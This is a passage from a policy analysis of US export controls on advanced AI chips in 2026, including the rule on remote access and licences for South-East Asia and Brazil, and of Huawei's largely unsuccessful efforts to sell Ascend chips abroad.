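China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who carried out or helped carry out the American measure might be breaking Chinese law on foreign sanctions. In principle, the Malaysian company could offend the US by using the chips, or China by refusing them on American instructions.

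If few foreign customers buy Ascend chips, the guidance makes it harder to tell why. Customers may not want the chips, Huawei may not have enough to sell, and American threats may also have put buyers off. A bank asked to finance an Ascend data centre would have to consider the legal risk even if Washington never prosecuted anyone.

### Subsidiaries and rented chips

The Diffusion Framework was abandoned but not formally repealed, so for a time nobody was sure which of its provisions still applied. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* reports that, on one reading, this left the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies in an unclear legal position for almost a year. Some may have used the time to buy advanced chips in countries such as Malaysia without a licence. According to Quartz (2026), the bureau responded in May 2026 that the licence requirement had been in force since 2023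 and still applied everywhere outside the United States. It did not tell data centres to switch off chips they already had.

Meanwhile, Washington relaxed its policy towards China itself. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials would review some chip sales to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. The seller had to have an independent laboratory test every shipment and give the bureau a list of remote users with links to China, Russia and six other places. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that selling Nvidia's H200 to China on these terms creates ambiguity and makes enforcement harder. The change also made diplomacy awkward, because American officials would now have to ask Malaysia to keep chips away from Chinese companies that could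 apply to buy some of them in China.

Chinese companies could still rent computing power abroad. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes a bill that the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 to give the bureau authority over remote access. According to Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, the British data-centre company Nscale supplied computing power in Norway to a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. This customer provided 73 per cent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Norway had been in the top tier of the Diffusion Framework, so a control limited to risky destinations would not have covered this rental.

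### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, which means that it applied at once while the public could still comment, in this case until 19 January 2027. Unusually, the bureau did not write it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. (By presidential order, American regulations now call AI "super intelligence".)

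One part of the rule covers rented chips. Washington still does not treat renting as an export, but it controls the shipment of chips according to how the data centre will use them. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre, in any country, needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Under American export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so suppliers cannot protect themselves by not asking. The bureau also expects them to look into indirect ownership.

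The licence requirement can also arise after the chips have been imported. For example, a Thai company that legally imports chips for local customers in 2027 would need a licence if it signed a contract with a large Chinese client a year later, even if the chips had not moved. The usual allowance for small amounts of American content does not apply, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres already serving such clients on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Officials will judge applications case by case.

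The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social-media users or products for shoppers. ByteDance runs one of the largest. But chips used to rank videos can also train language models, so preventing misuse of the exemption depends on how well someone checks what customers are running.

### What 12 million TPP means

The summary at the head of the rule does not define a significant volume. Morrison Foerster find the figure in the new section 744.24, which sets it at more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, and Wiley gives the same number. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so

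989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP per chip, and

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips.

That is about 760 H100s, or 95 of the eight-chip servers in which Nvidia usually sells them. Because the limit is set in TPP, it takes fewer of the newer chips to reach it. A B200 scores roughly 36,000, so about 330 are enough.

The next table converts other quantities in the same way. They measure different things, so they give only a sense of scale.

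| Quantity | TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power a data centre may provide to Chinese-headquartered clients without a licence, 2026 rule | 12 million | about 760 |
| Small orders exempt from the Diffusion Framework's quotas, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | about 1,700 |
| ByteDance's 2,000 B200s in Norway | 72 million | about 4,550 |
| Diffusion Framework's quota for a middle-tier country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | about 50,000 |

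The Norwegian arrangement is about six times over the limit, so it would need a licence unless the chips only run recommender systems.

A customer below the limit can still train a large model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, on a version of the H100 with slower connections. The same training would take about five months on 758 of those chips. DeepSeek's count left out earlier experiments, and models have grown since, so the limit probably constrains companies that are trying to match the leading American ones. It would do little to stop a Chinese start-up from adapting an existing model.

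The rule counts "linked" data centres together, meaning those that share resources and balance their workloads as a single system, to keep operators from staying under the limit by dividing a client's work between several buildings. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating their Chinese clients from the rest. It is less clear whether clients also count together, because the introduction to the rule refers to "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another. A data centre that rents 300 H100s to each of three Chinese firms might therefore have to count them as 900 or as three separate groups of 300.

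### Licences for five countries

The other main part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whoever the final user is. The bureau considers the risk of diversion there unacceptably high. US officials suspect a Singapore company, Megaspeed, of passing on Nvidia chips, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The Commerce Secretary can add further countries after consulting other officials.

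Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need these licences as long as someone files monthly reports, which Morrison Foerster says is the exporter's duty. An American cloud company in Johor can therefore import chips fairly easily, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for a licence and wait. The American company still needs a licence to rent to large Chinese clients. But the exception gives Malaysian users a reason to rent from American companies instead of building their own data centres. Renting would bring them further into the American stack and leave them with less control.

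Governments as well as firms face penalties. The bureau will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and the possible consequences it lists include import restrictions and a lower status in the export-control system. CoCom had imposed no real penalty on third countries that refused to cooperate.

The rule also tightens checks on factories and packaging firms that make advanced chips for designers in countries that need a licence. It formally repeals the Diffusion Framework, eighteen months after the government abandoned it, and restores the licence requirements for the several dozen countries that the 2023 rule covered, including the Gulf states.

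### How the countries and Congress reacted

Singapore's ministries said they were studying the measure and talking to affected companies and American officials, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026). Ang's *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026) reports that a government spokesperson called Singapore a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone firms using their Singapore connections to evade other countries' laws. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong then offered to help the United States check how companies in Singapore use AI chips, according to Tham's *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (2026). CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) reports that by 18 November the two governments had agreed to follow up on arrangements for "continued trusted access" to American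 technology.

Singapore struck much the same bargain with Washington in the 1980s. Wong's offer is important for a small state that guards its reputation for neutrality, but it concerns American chips and American rules, and would not give anyone a way to inspect Chinese chips in Singapore.

Malaysia reacted more cautiously. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the position of data centres that serve third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Four days before the bureau released the rule, the government had said it was considering a law to supervise data centres and the use of high-performance chips, according to *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026), from the South Korean news site iNews24. The same article cites Ong Kian Ming,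 a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, who told Bloomberg he expected the American move to reduce demand for AI computing in South-East Asia's existing and planned data centres, perhaps most of all in Malaysia, but also in Thailand and Indonesia.

If Ong is right, a good part of the region's boom was Chinese demand for American chips. A data centre in Malaysia that uses American chips may serve a client in Beijing, so it is hard to treat such centres as a sign of attachment to either side.

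John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying it closed loopholes that China had exploited for years. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), is more sceptical about the motives. It notes that the Commerce Department was under pressure after reports that it had ignored smuggling, and that President Trump was about to meet President Xi Jinping. Trump often takes action on technology before such meetings, so third countries may wonder how long the rule will last.

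### What each side offers

The United States promotes AI exports as well as restricting them. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to export "full-stack" AI packages. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data-centre equipment, cloud services, models, security measures and applications, and name the countries they want to sell to. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. The packages must still comply with export controls, so one for Malaysia may need a US export licence as well as a US subsidy.

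The programme responds to countries' practice of mixing suppliers. A buyer that takes every layer from one group of American companies has less room to add a Chinese model or cloud. A government that wants to hedge may therefore prefer to buy only the chips.

The Gulf has had the most attention. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised HUMAIN of Saudi Arabia and G42 of the United Arab Emirates to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, notes that the department did not publish those requirements, and argues that publishing them would show other countries how to qualify. It also notes that a one-gigawatt data-centre complex needs roughly 500,000 such chips, so 35,000 would fill about 7 per cent of one. The institute considers the precedent more important than the size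 of the sale, because later and larger sales can follow the same procedure.

China asks for less than the United States does, and its offers are vaguer. At the United Nations in September 2024, its foreign minister presented a plan to help developing countries with AI infrastructure and skills, including ten training workshops by the end of 2025. On 16 November 2026, the day the American rule became public, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said in Manila that China had agreed to closer cooperation on AI, with technology transfer and more training for Malaysians (The Star, *Malaysia, China agree to AI, tech transfer cooperation, says PM Anwar*, 2026). The timing suggests a link but is weak evidence of one, because South-East Asian leaders were in Manila for a summit anyway and governments rarely negotiate such an agreement in a day.

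Training and technology transfer also leave a country free to keep buying from the United States. Malaysia accepted China's offer and asked Washington for clarification within the same week, as would be expected of a hedging government. Huawei's localisation in North Africa did little to build local skills, which is a reason for caution about how much technology will be transferred.

### China's own draft controls

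Beijing has begun to restrict exports too. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable and says the controls are partly meant to prevent misuse.

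What matters under the draft is how the technology reaches the foreign user:

| What happens | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| A firm in Jakarta uses a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface | Not covered |
| It downloads a model that is already public | Exempt |
| A Chinese company exports technology as open source | Simplified licensing |
| A Chinese company installs a restricted model in a data centre in Jakarta | Covered |

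ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, so the proposal already has some force.

Washington has just extended its controls to remote use, but the Chinese draft would leave remote use alone and control what leaves the country. Foreign users would stay connected to servers that a Chinese company runs and could switch off. A foreign bank or ministry that wanted to run a restricted Chinese model on its own machines, perhaps to avoid sending its data abroad, would need Beijing's permission. The transfer of technology promised to Malaysia may also need a licence if that technology is on the list.

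This weakens one reason to buy from China, which is that its suppliers attach fewer conditions. American models were hardly a safer choice in 2026, because Washington's order in June had led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. But a government that turned to China to escape foreign export controls would now face Chinese ones. The exception is models that are already public, which neither Washington nor Beijing can easily take back.

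### Whether to sell widely

Americans who see China as a rival disagree about what technology to sell to other countries. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, and Nvidia under Jensen Huang have argued for selling widely. They reason that other countries will build data centres anyway, and that if American chips are hard to get, Huawei will win the orders, use the revenue to develop better chips, and gain programmers who write software for them. Nvidia's own position depends heavily on CUDA, the software that developers use to program its chips, and each new customer gives developers more reason to learn it. The Middle East Institute makes a similar case for the Gulf sales, which it expects to keep the region using American technology.

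Supporters of strict controls answer that Huawei cannot win foreign orders because it makes too few chips to fill them. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei would be able to make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all of them would go to Chinese companies. That is less than half the number of chips in a one-gigawatt complex, and each was weaker than Nvidia's best. A third country that failed to get an American licence would then have to wait, or rent from an American cloud company. Several governments and companies did look at Huawei's Ascend chips, but doing so did not commit them to buying any.

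The first reactions to the November rule fit this view. Singapore offered to help with inspections and Malaysia asked how to comply, which is how countries behave in the model of Clayton and colleagues when the alternative supplier is a poor substitute. But both governments reacted within days of the rule, and both have reasons to be polite in public whatever they are planning.

The ByteDance case also weakens the argument for selling widely. Sacks and Nvidia assume that a chip sold to a third country serves that country. If a Chinese company rents the chip, the sale supplies the rival that the controls were meant to hold back and does little to tie the host country to American technology. Selling widely is compatible with policing who rents the chips, and the administration is attempting both, but the policing reduces the demand that made many of the data centres profitable.

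Sacks and Nvidia have a stronger argument about the longer term. Huawei's chip shortage could ease within a few years, while data centres and programmers' habits last longer. A country such as Malaysia has also had reason to doubt American intentions. It faced a US quota in January 2025, which Washington dropped in May, and it needed licences from November 2026. Even a government that much prefers Nvidia's chips might therefore want a second supplier, and it could start training engineers on Ascend chips well before Huawei has many to sell.

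How much harm the controls do will therefore depend partly on how quickly the bureau handles applications. The Middle East Institute notes that advanced chips lead in performance only briefly before the next generation arrives, and that delays can wipe out much of the return on a data centre. A Malaysian or Brazilian company that waits a year for a licence may be little better off than one that is refused.

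## Huawei's AI chips in other countries, 2025 to 2026

A company that doesn't want to wait for an American licence could in principle buy AI chips from Huawei instead. Since 2025 Huawei has offered its Ascend chips to possible customers in Malaysia, the Gulf, Thailand and Egypt, and has considered launching them in Latin America and South Korea. As of late August 2026 it had spent more than a year trying to sell the chips abroad without completing a deal, according to Stan (2026), in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*. No completed sale has come to light since. Much of the public information about these talks comes from unnamed sources who spoke to the news agency Bloomberg, so details may be missing, but the overall result is fairly clear.

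| Place | What Huawei offered or planned | News report | Latest known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, private project | About 3,000 Ascend chips | May 2025 | Huawei said it had sold none |
| United Arab Emirates | Ascend 910Bs, in the low thousands | July 2025 | No known deal; the Emirati firm G42 got US approval for Nvidia chips in November 2025 |
| Saudi Arabia | Ascend 910Bs, in the low thousands | July 2025 | No known deal; the Saudi firm HUMAIN got the same approval |
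| Thailand | Ascend 910Bs, in the low thousands | July 2025 | No known deal |
| Latin America | Ascend 950s inside Huawei's own cloud | June 2026 | Under study, with no date |
| South Korea | First launch of Ascend chips there | July 2026 | Launch planned for the last quarter of 2026; no known sale |
| Egypt | 2,008 Ascend chips | August 2026 | Egypt signed for an Nvidia-based data centre in September; no known decision on Huawei's bid |
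| Malaysia, government project | Ascend 910Cs, number unknown | September 2026 | No known decision |

### Malaysia, the Gulf and Thailand

In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister, Teo Nie Ching, launched a national AI programme and said it would run on Huawei's Ascend chips. Lim (2025), in *The U.S. is targeting Huawei's AI chips*, reports that David Sacks shared the news the next day as a reason to scrap American quotas on chip exports. Teo's office then withdrew the remarks. Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had bought none.

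By September 2026, Malaysia's government was again considering Huawei chips, this time for its own AI project. The 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project is meant to give the country more control over national data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). Telekom Malaysia, a state-linked company, manages it (Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*). The government was leaning towards the Ascend 910C, one of the chips that Washington had warned foreigners not to use.

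Stan (2026) notes in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* that no foreign government had openly chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones before. Malaysia had not yet done so either. On 8 September, Wang (2026) reported in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* that nobody had announced a supplier. According to Сизов (2026) in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*, a person familiar with the government's discussions said the government saw the choice as purely commercial. A government that expected to displease the US would have reason to say that whatever its motives.

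In the Gulf, Huawei was competing with far larger American offers. According to a July 2025 Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives, the UAE and Saudi Arabia had recently struck deals for well over a million chips from the American companies Nvidia and AMD, for delivery over several years. Huawei was offering a few thousand of its older 910Bs and keeping the better 910C for Chinese firms. Emirati organisations showed no interest. Talks with Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority had gone further, and one person called them advanced, but a Saudi state-backed AI fund had already said it would pull out of China if the United States asked.

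Chinese technology companies have signed dozens of agreements in the two Gulf states since 2018. Much of this work involves surveillance and smart cities, and the largest contract with a published value is a $206 million joint venture (Lee 2026, *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*). These agreements did not lead the two states to buy Huawei's Ascend chips, which is some evidence against the idea that a country that buys one layer of a supplier's technology will go on to buy the next.

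The Latin American and South Korean plans were less advanced. In *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026), the head of Huawei's regional cloud business gave no timetable and said the new Ascend 950 family was still in the early stages of deployment even in China. *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge* (Chen, 2026) covers the South Korean launch. South Korea is an American ally that can buy Nvidia's chips, so a customer there would more likely want a lower price or a second supplier than a replacement for chips it could no longer buy.

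### Egypt

Huawei presented its designs for North African AI data centres at a summit in Egypt in April 2026, according to Arab Finance's *Huawei unveils North Africa AI strategy at AI Data Center Innovation Summit* (2026). The Egyptian government later invited bids for such centres. Huawei proposed 1,408 Ascend 950DTs, its best chips at the time, for training AI models. It offered another 600 chips, either 950s or old 910Bs, for two clusters for inference, which means running trained models. It promised to build everything in 12 months. The centres would serve the armed forces, surveillance and public services, including the national population database, according to Adeli's *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* (2026).

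The US State Department responded by trying to assemble a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. China's president, Xi Jinping, arrived in Cairo on 1 September and agreed with President Sisi to "expand cooperation" on AI. A week later, Egypt announced a data centre that will use Nvidia chips. The business arm of the British firm Vodafone, the Egyptian engineering company Elsewedy Electric and Cassava Technologies are to build it. The Peninsula describes Cassava as Nvidia's main partner in Africa. Egypt's communications ministry then began preparing a memorandum of understanding with Nvidia itself, according to *Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups* (Whitehead, 2026).

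The Nvidia project is much bigger than Huawei's. It will start with 20 megawatts of power and may grow to 200, Williams (2026), in *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre*, reports. The Middle East Institute's estimate of 500,000 leading Nvidia chips per gigawatt works out at 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. So the first phase could run about

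20,000 kW ÷ 2 kW = 10,000 chips.

Huawei's 2,008 chips would have the power of only a few hundred top Nvidia ones, by the estimate that Stan gives.

It is less certain that Huawei's bid has failed. Egypt could in principle have both projects, because Cassava plans to rent computing to customers, whom Vodafone will help to find, while Huawei had bid to build clusters for the state. The Nvidia project may also be slow. By 7 November its partners had announced no construction milestones or customer contracts. Cassava had promised Nvidia computing in South Africa by June 2025 but started installing it only in March 2026. Egypt has been short of electricity for years, and Elsewedy still has to build substations and cables.

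Huawei's offer seems to have been useful to Egypt anyway. The State Department was already working on a counter-offer when the bid became public, and an American-designed alternative arrived soon after Xi left. The bid may not have brought about the Nvidia deal, since the deal's partners must have been negotiating for some time. But a government that wants better terms from Washington has good reason to invite a Chinese bid, even if it would rather not accept it.

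### How many chips Huawei can make

In September 2026 Huawei said it was limiting foreign sales because it could not meet demand even in China (Shqipmedia's *Lufta e çipave IA/ Huawei kufizon shitjet jashtë Kinës, kërkesa tejkalon prodhimin*, 2026). Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said the company had no plans for now to expand fully overseas, and urged its suppliers to work faster and make more (Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了*, 2026). His wording does not rule out a few selected sales abroad. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, took the announcement to mean that AMD and Nvidia no longer had to worry.

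The statement came within two weeks of Egypt's Nvidia deal, so Huawei may have been playing down its failure to win customers. The shortage is real, however. The 910C had already sold out in China by late August, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026). Huawei also could not have raised prices for the 950DT so sharply if it had unsold chips. Huxiu cites a Reuters report that quotes for the 950DT had risen by 20 to 50 per cent in two months. Bloomberg put the increase at 60 per cent, in an article that The Straits Times ran as *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

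Huawei does not publish its output, so the table combines American estimates, company announcements and a calculation.

| Quantity | Chips |
|---|---|
| Huawei's bid in Egypt, 2026 | 2,008 |
| Private plan in Malaysia, 2025 | about 3,000 |
| Nvidia GB300s that Washington approved for HUMAIN and G42, November 2025 | up to 35,000 |
| Ascend 950DTs that DeepSeek plans to install in Inner Mongolia | at least 160,000 |
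| US estimate of Huawei's output in 2025 | up to 200,000 |
| Ascend 910Cs in large systems by September 2026 | perhaps 384,000 |
| Chinese demand for AI chips in 2025 | more than 1 million |
| Nvidia and AMD chips in the Gulf deals of 2025, over several years | well over 1 million |

Huawei says customers have installed a thousand or more 910C "SuperPods", which are groups of chips linked closely enough to work almost as one machine. The figure of 384,000 chips assumes that each SuperPod contains 384, like Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system, but some may contain fewer.

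Chip counts also overstate Huawei's computing power, because Nvidia's chips are more powerful. If "a few hundred" Nvidia chips in the comparison with Egypt means 300 to 500, each is as powerful as four to seven Ascends. DeepSeek's 160,000 Ascends would then equal about 24,000 to 40,000 top Nvidia chips. That is the largest Ascend project whose size is public, and it would provide about as much computing power as the chips covered by one American approval for two companies in the Gulf. The ratio is rough and varies with the task.

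Huxiu reports that Nvidia's data-centre business took in $89 billion in the three months to 26 July 2026, or almost $1 billion a day. The whole budget of Malaysia's project equals about half a day of that revenue.

### What holds production back

Huawei's AI chips need a finely printed processor with high-bandwidth memory beside it, and Huawei has trouble getting enough of either. The best way to print the processor is with ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, which China cannot buy. Chinese factories use an older technique with longer wavelengths of light, so they print the finest patterns in several passes, which takes longer and usually spoils more chips. China is developing its own extreme-ultraviolet machines but does not yet have them in production.

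Phones compete with AI chips for the same factories. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, said China's advanced factories could not meet demand for both. He hopes that more Chinese chip capacity will one day let Huawei sell devices with its own chips abroad, according to *Huawei doubles down on smartphones as EV sales slow* (2026).

American export controls have cut Huawei off from the latest memory made by SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The 950s are the first Ascend chips to use memory that Huawei designed itself, but the company has revealed little about how much of it the company can produce. Huxiu attributes the higher prices mainly to the rising cost of this kind of memory.

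Huawei also depended on a foreign factory for an important part of its earlier supply of AI chips. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had obtained 2.9 million 910B dies, the main pieces of silicon in the chip, from TSMC in Taiwan. The American estimate of 200,000 chips for 2025 does not include this stockpile, which will matter less as Huawei moves to newer designs.

The American rule of November 2026 on rented chips could make Huawei's shortage worse. If Chinese companies can rent fewer Nvidia chips in Malaysia or Norway, they will probably want more Ascends at home. Until more factories are ready, that extra demand would leave fewer chips for foreign buyers. Martin Lau, president of the Chinese internet company Tencent, expects the rule to hurt China's AI industry in the short term but speed up the development of Chinese alternatives, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила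 первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026).

The shortage prevents Huawei from supplying a million chips to the Gulf, but the failure of its smaller offers must owe more to customers' opinions of the chips, the American alternatives and the American warning. Egypt's order would have been just over 1 per cent of DeepSeek's, so Huawei could surely have filled it. Malaysia might want more, but if it spent half its budget on chips at about $12,000 each, roughly the Chinese price of an Ascend 950PR, it could buy only around 20,000, an eighth of DeepSeek's order.

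### What the buyer gets

American officials and Huawei itself estimated in 2025 that Ascend chips trailed Nvidia's by a generation or more. The gap matters more for training models than for running them. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still train their models mostly on Nvidia chips, but rely more on Chinese chips to run them. Ascends could therefore be good enough for a ministry that wants to answer citizens' questions with an existing model. However, 70 per cent of the chips in Huawei's Egyptian bid were for training.

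Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. It has announced systems with 15,488 chips, and says that SuperPods will soon let customers link as many as 100,000. This helps a Chinese company that has money, electricity and a place near the front of the queue for chips. It is less attractive to a foreign government that can get only 2,000 chips. It also suits a country such as Egypt less well, because Egypt is short of electricity and several weaker chips generally use more of it than one strong chip doing the same work.

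Engineers who move programs written with Nvidia's CUDA software to Huawei's Ascend chips may also have to rewrite code, find new errors and learn different tools. DeepSeek has made this easier by publishing components, including one called DeepGEMM-Ascend, that let developers use the same Python commands on both kinds of chip. A customer that mainly wants to run DeepSeek's models may therefore have little to rewrite, much less than a customer with years of its own Nvidia programs.

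A buyer such as Malaysia would also want some assurance that Huawei will sell it later chips. Malaysia would be starting with the Ascend 910C, which is already behind the 950. Huawei plans to release the 960 in 2027 and the 970 in 2028, and says each generation will double the computing power of the one before. But it has just told foreign customers that Chinese customers come first.

### Buying, renting and sending data to China

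Foreign customers can use Ascend chips without owning them. In 2025 Huawei offered customers in the Gulf and Thailand remote access to a CloudMatrix 384 system in China, because it had no 910Cs to spare for export. Huawei has since developed two kinds of service.

Huawei Cloud opened its Ascend 950 computing service to overseas customers on 30 November 2026, two months after its launch in China, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei had announced the schedule in September, the same month it said it was limiting foreign sales. The two decisions are compatible because Huawei can reassign a rented chip to someone in China when a foreign contract ends, which it can't do with a chip it has sold to Malaysia.

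The service is for large jobs, such as training a model, which may require thousands of chips to work together for weeks. The failure of one chip can stop them all. Huawei says that its system can keep a training run going for 40 days and recover from a failure within 10 minutes, but customers will need to test this themselves.

A new cluster in Shantou, on China's southern coast, offers a simpler service that Chinese companies call "token export". Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models read and produce. A user abroad sends a request to China, Ascend 950DT chips process it there, and the answer goes back. ServerNews reports that the cluster started work in mid-November 2026 and cost 1 billion yuan, or $150 million. Guangdong Tianyima Information Industry, a Chinese company, operates it beside a landing station for China Telecom's undersea cables.

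Distance is not much of an obstacle. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so for a customer 3,000 kilometres away by cable the trip there and back takes

2 × 3,000 ÷ 200,000 = 0.03 seconds.

A language model usually needs far longer than that to write its answer.

Shantou is also a small project by American standards. Dealers were asking 80,000 yuan for the lesser 950PR, so the operator's whole billion yuan would have bought only 12,500 of them. Buildings, networks and cooling must have taken a good part of that money.

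The customer gives up more control with each step away from ownership.

| Route | What the customer controls | What stops if the supplier withdraws | Whose law matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | The machines, the data and who may use them | Updates, spare parts and later models; the chips keep running for a time | The buyer's own, American rules on Ascend chips and Chinese export law |
| Renting from Huawei Cloud | Its own programs, and its data as far as the contract allows | The computing, at once | That of the country where the servers are, Chinese law over Huawei and possibly American rules |
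| Using a service in China | What it chooses to send | The service, at once | Chinese law, and the customer's own law on sending data abroad |

Buyers of Huawei's Ascend chips face the clearest legal risk from the United States, which claims authority over Ascend chips even in a Malaysian data centre. It is less clear whether a company that rents the chips by the hour counts as using them. Customers who only send questions to an AI service in Shantou never handle a chip, and the United States would find them hard to identify. American law is probably weakest in their case, and Chinese law strongest. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to assist state intelligence work, and an operator in Shantou cannot easily refuse an official's request.

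The location of Huawei Cloud's servers affects how well a customer's own courts can protect its data. If a Brazilian bank rents Ascend chips in São Paulo, Brazilian courts can order the local data centre to protect the bank's records, though Beijing still has authority over the parent company. Brazilian judges can also punish the bank for sending data to servers in China, but they can do little about what happens to it there.

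Governments have mostly wanted the control that comes with owning chips. Malaysia's project is meant to keep sensitive data in the country. Egypt wanted computers for its armed forces and population register, and could hardly send that data to Shantou, China. Huawei can serve foreign customers most easily from China, but this is of little use for such work. It may suit private companies better, particularly those that want cheap answers and have little sensitive data. A software firm in Jakarta can try the service for a month and then switch suppliers, so it need not become as dependent on Huawei as a ministry with its own Ascend data centre might.

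### What denial caused

Huawei announced the first Ascend chips in October 2018, seven months before the United States put it on the Entity List, so American controls did not create Ascend. But they did bring it customers. Chinese companies that would have preferred Nvidia could no longer buy its best chips, so they had a reason to accept worse ones and rewrite their software. Xu now says that Ascend has overtaken Nvidia in sales in China. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) notes that the claim rests on Huawei's own data, and Huawei has not published the shares. Nvidia gave the claim some support in its August 2026 report to investors, which warns that the company's difficulties in China are helping rivals gain customers and developers.

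The Chinese government probably provides some of Huawei's protection at home, much as Comecon's planners protected Ryad. Nvidia said that it would struggle to design a competitive chip for China that both the US and Chinese governments would approve. The US had allowed it to sell some H200s there since February, but Nvidia sold fewer than it was permitted to, and they brought in less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue for the quarter.

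The controls do less to explain why Huawei wants to export. It does not need foreign customers to reach scale, because it already has more orders at home than it can fill. It could sell any chip it sends to Egypt in China instead, at a rising price. But Huawei had spent two decades building a foreign business before the restrictions, and Bloomberg describes it as leading a campaign, with Beijing's support, to export Chinese technology. Stan points out that even a small completed sale would show that foreigners want Ascends and that Huawei can deliver them. Rivalry with the United States makes showing this more valuable, but a Chinese company with a good AI chip would probably have tried to sell it abroad anyway.

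There is also no clear case of a third country turning to Huawei's Ascend chips because it had lost access to Nvidia's. The Gulf states and Egypt got American chips. Malaysia is harder to judge. It was considering Huawei two months before it needed a licence for every advanced American chip, but the Commerce Department had drafted such a rule by July 2025, and Malaysian officials must have known that it might come. They also wanted to keep data at home, which would have been a reason to build a national system in any case. If Malaysia does choose the 910C, uncertainty about American supply will probably have been one of several reasons.

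The evidence that denial limits exports is much stronger. Without the controls, Huawei could have had its chips made in Taiwan and bought memory from South Korea. The 2.9 million dies it got from TSMC give some idea of the volumes it might have reached. But it would also have had to compete with Nvidia in China, where many of its present customers would have chosen Nvidia instead. Nobody can say whether Huawei would now be exporting more Ascend chips or would have stopped making them.

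If Chinese factories expanded faster than Chinese demand, Huawei would have chips to spare and the same reasons to sell them abroad. Engineers who had been renting Ascends in the meantime would already know how to use them. Kessler, who gave Congress the estimate of 200,000 chips, also warned it not to take too much comfort in Huawei's low production, because China had global ambitions.

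## Chinese AI models in other countries, 2025 to 2026

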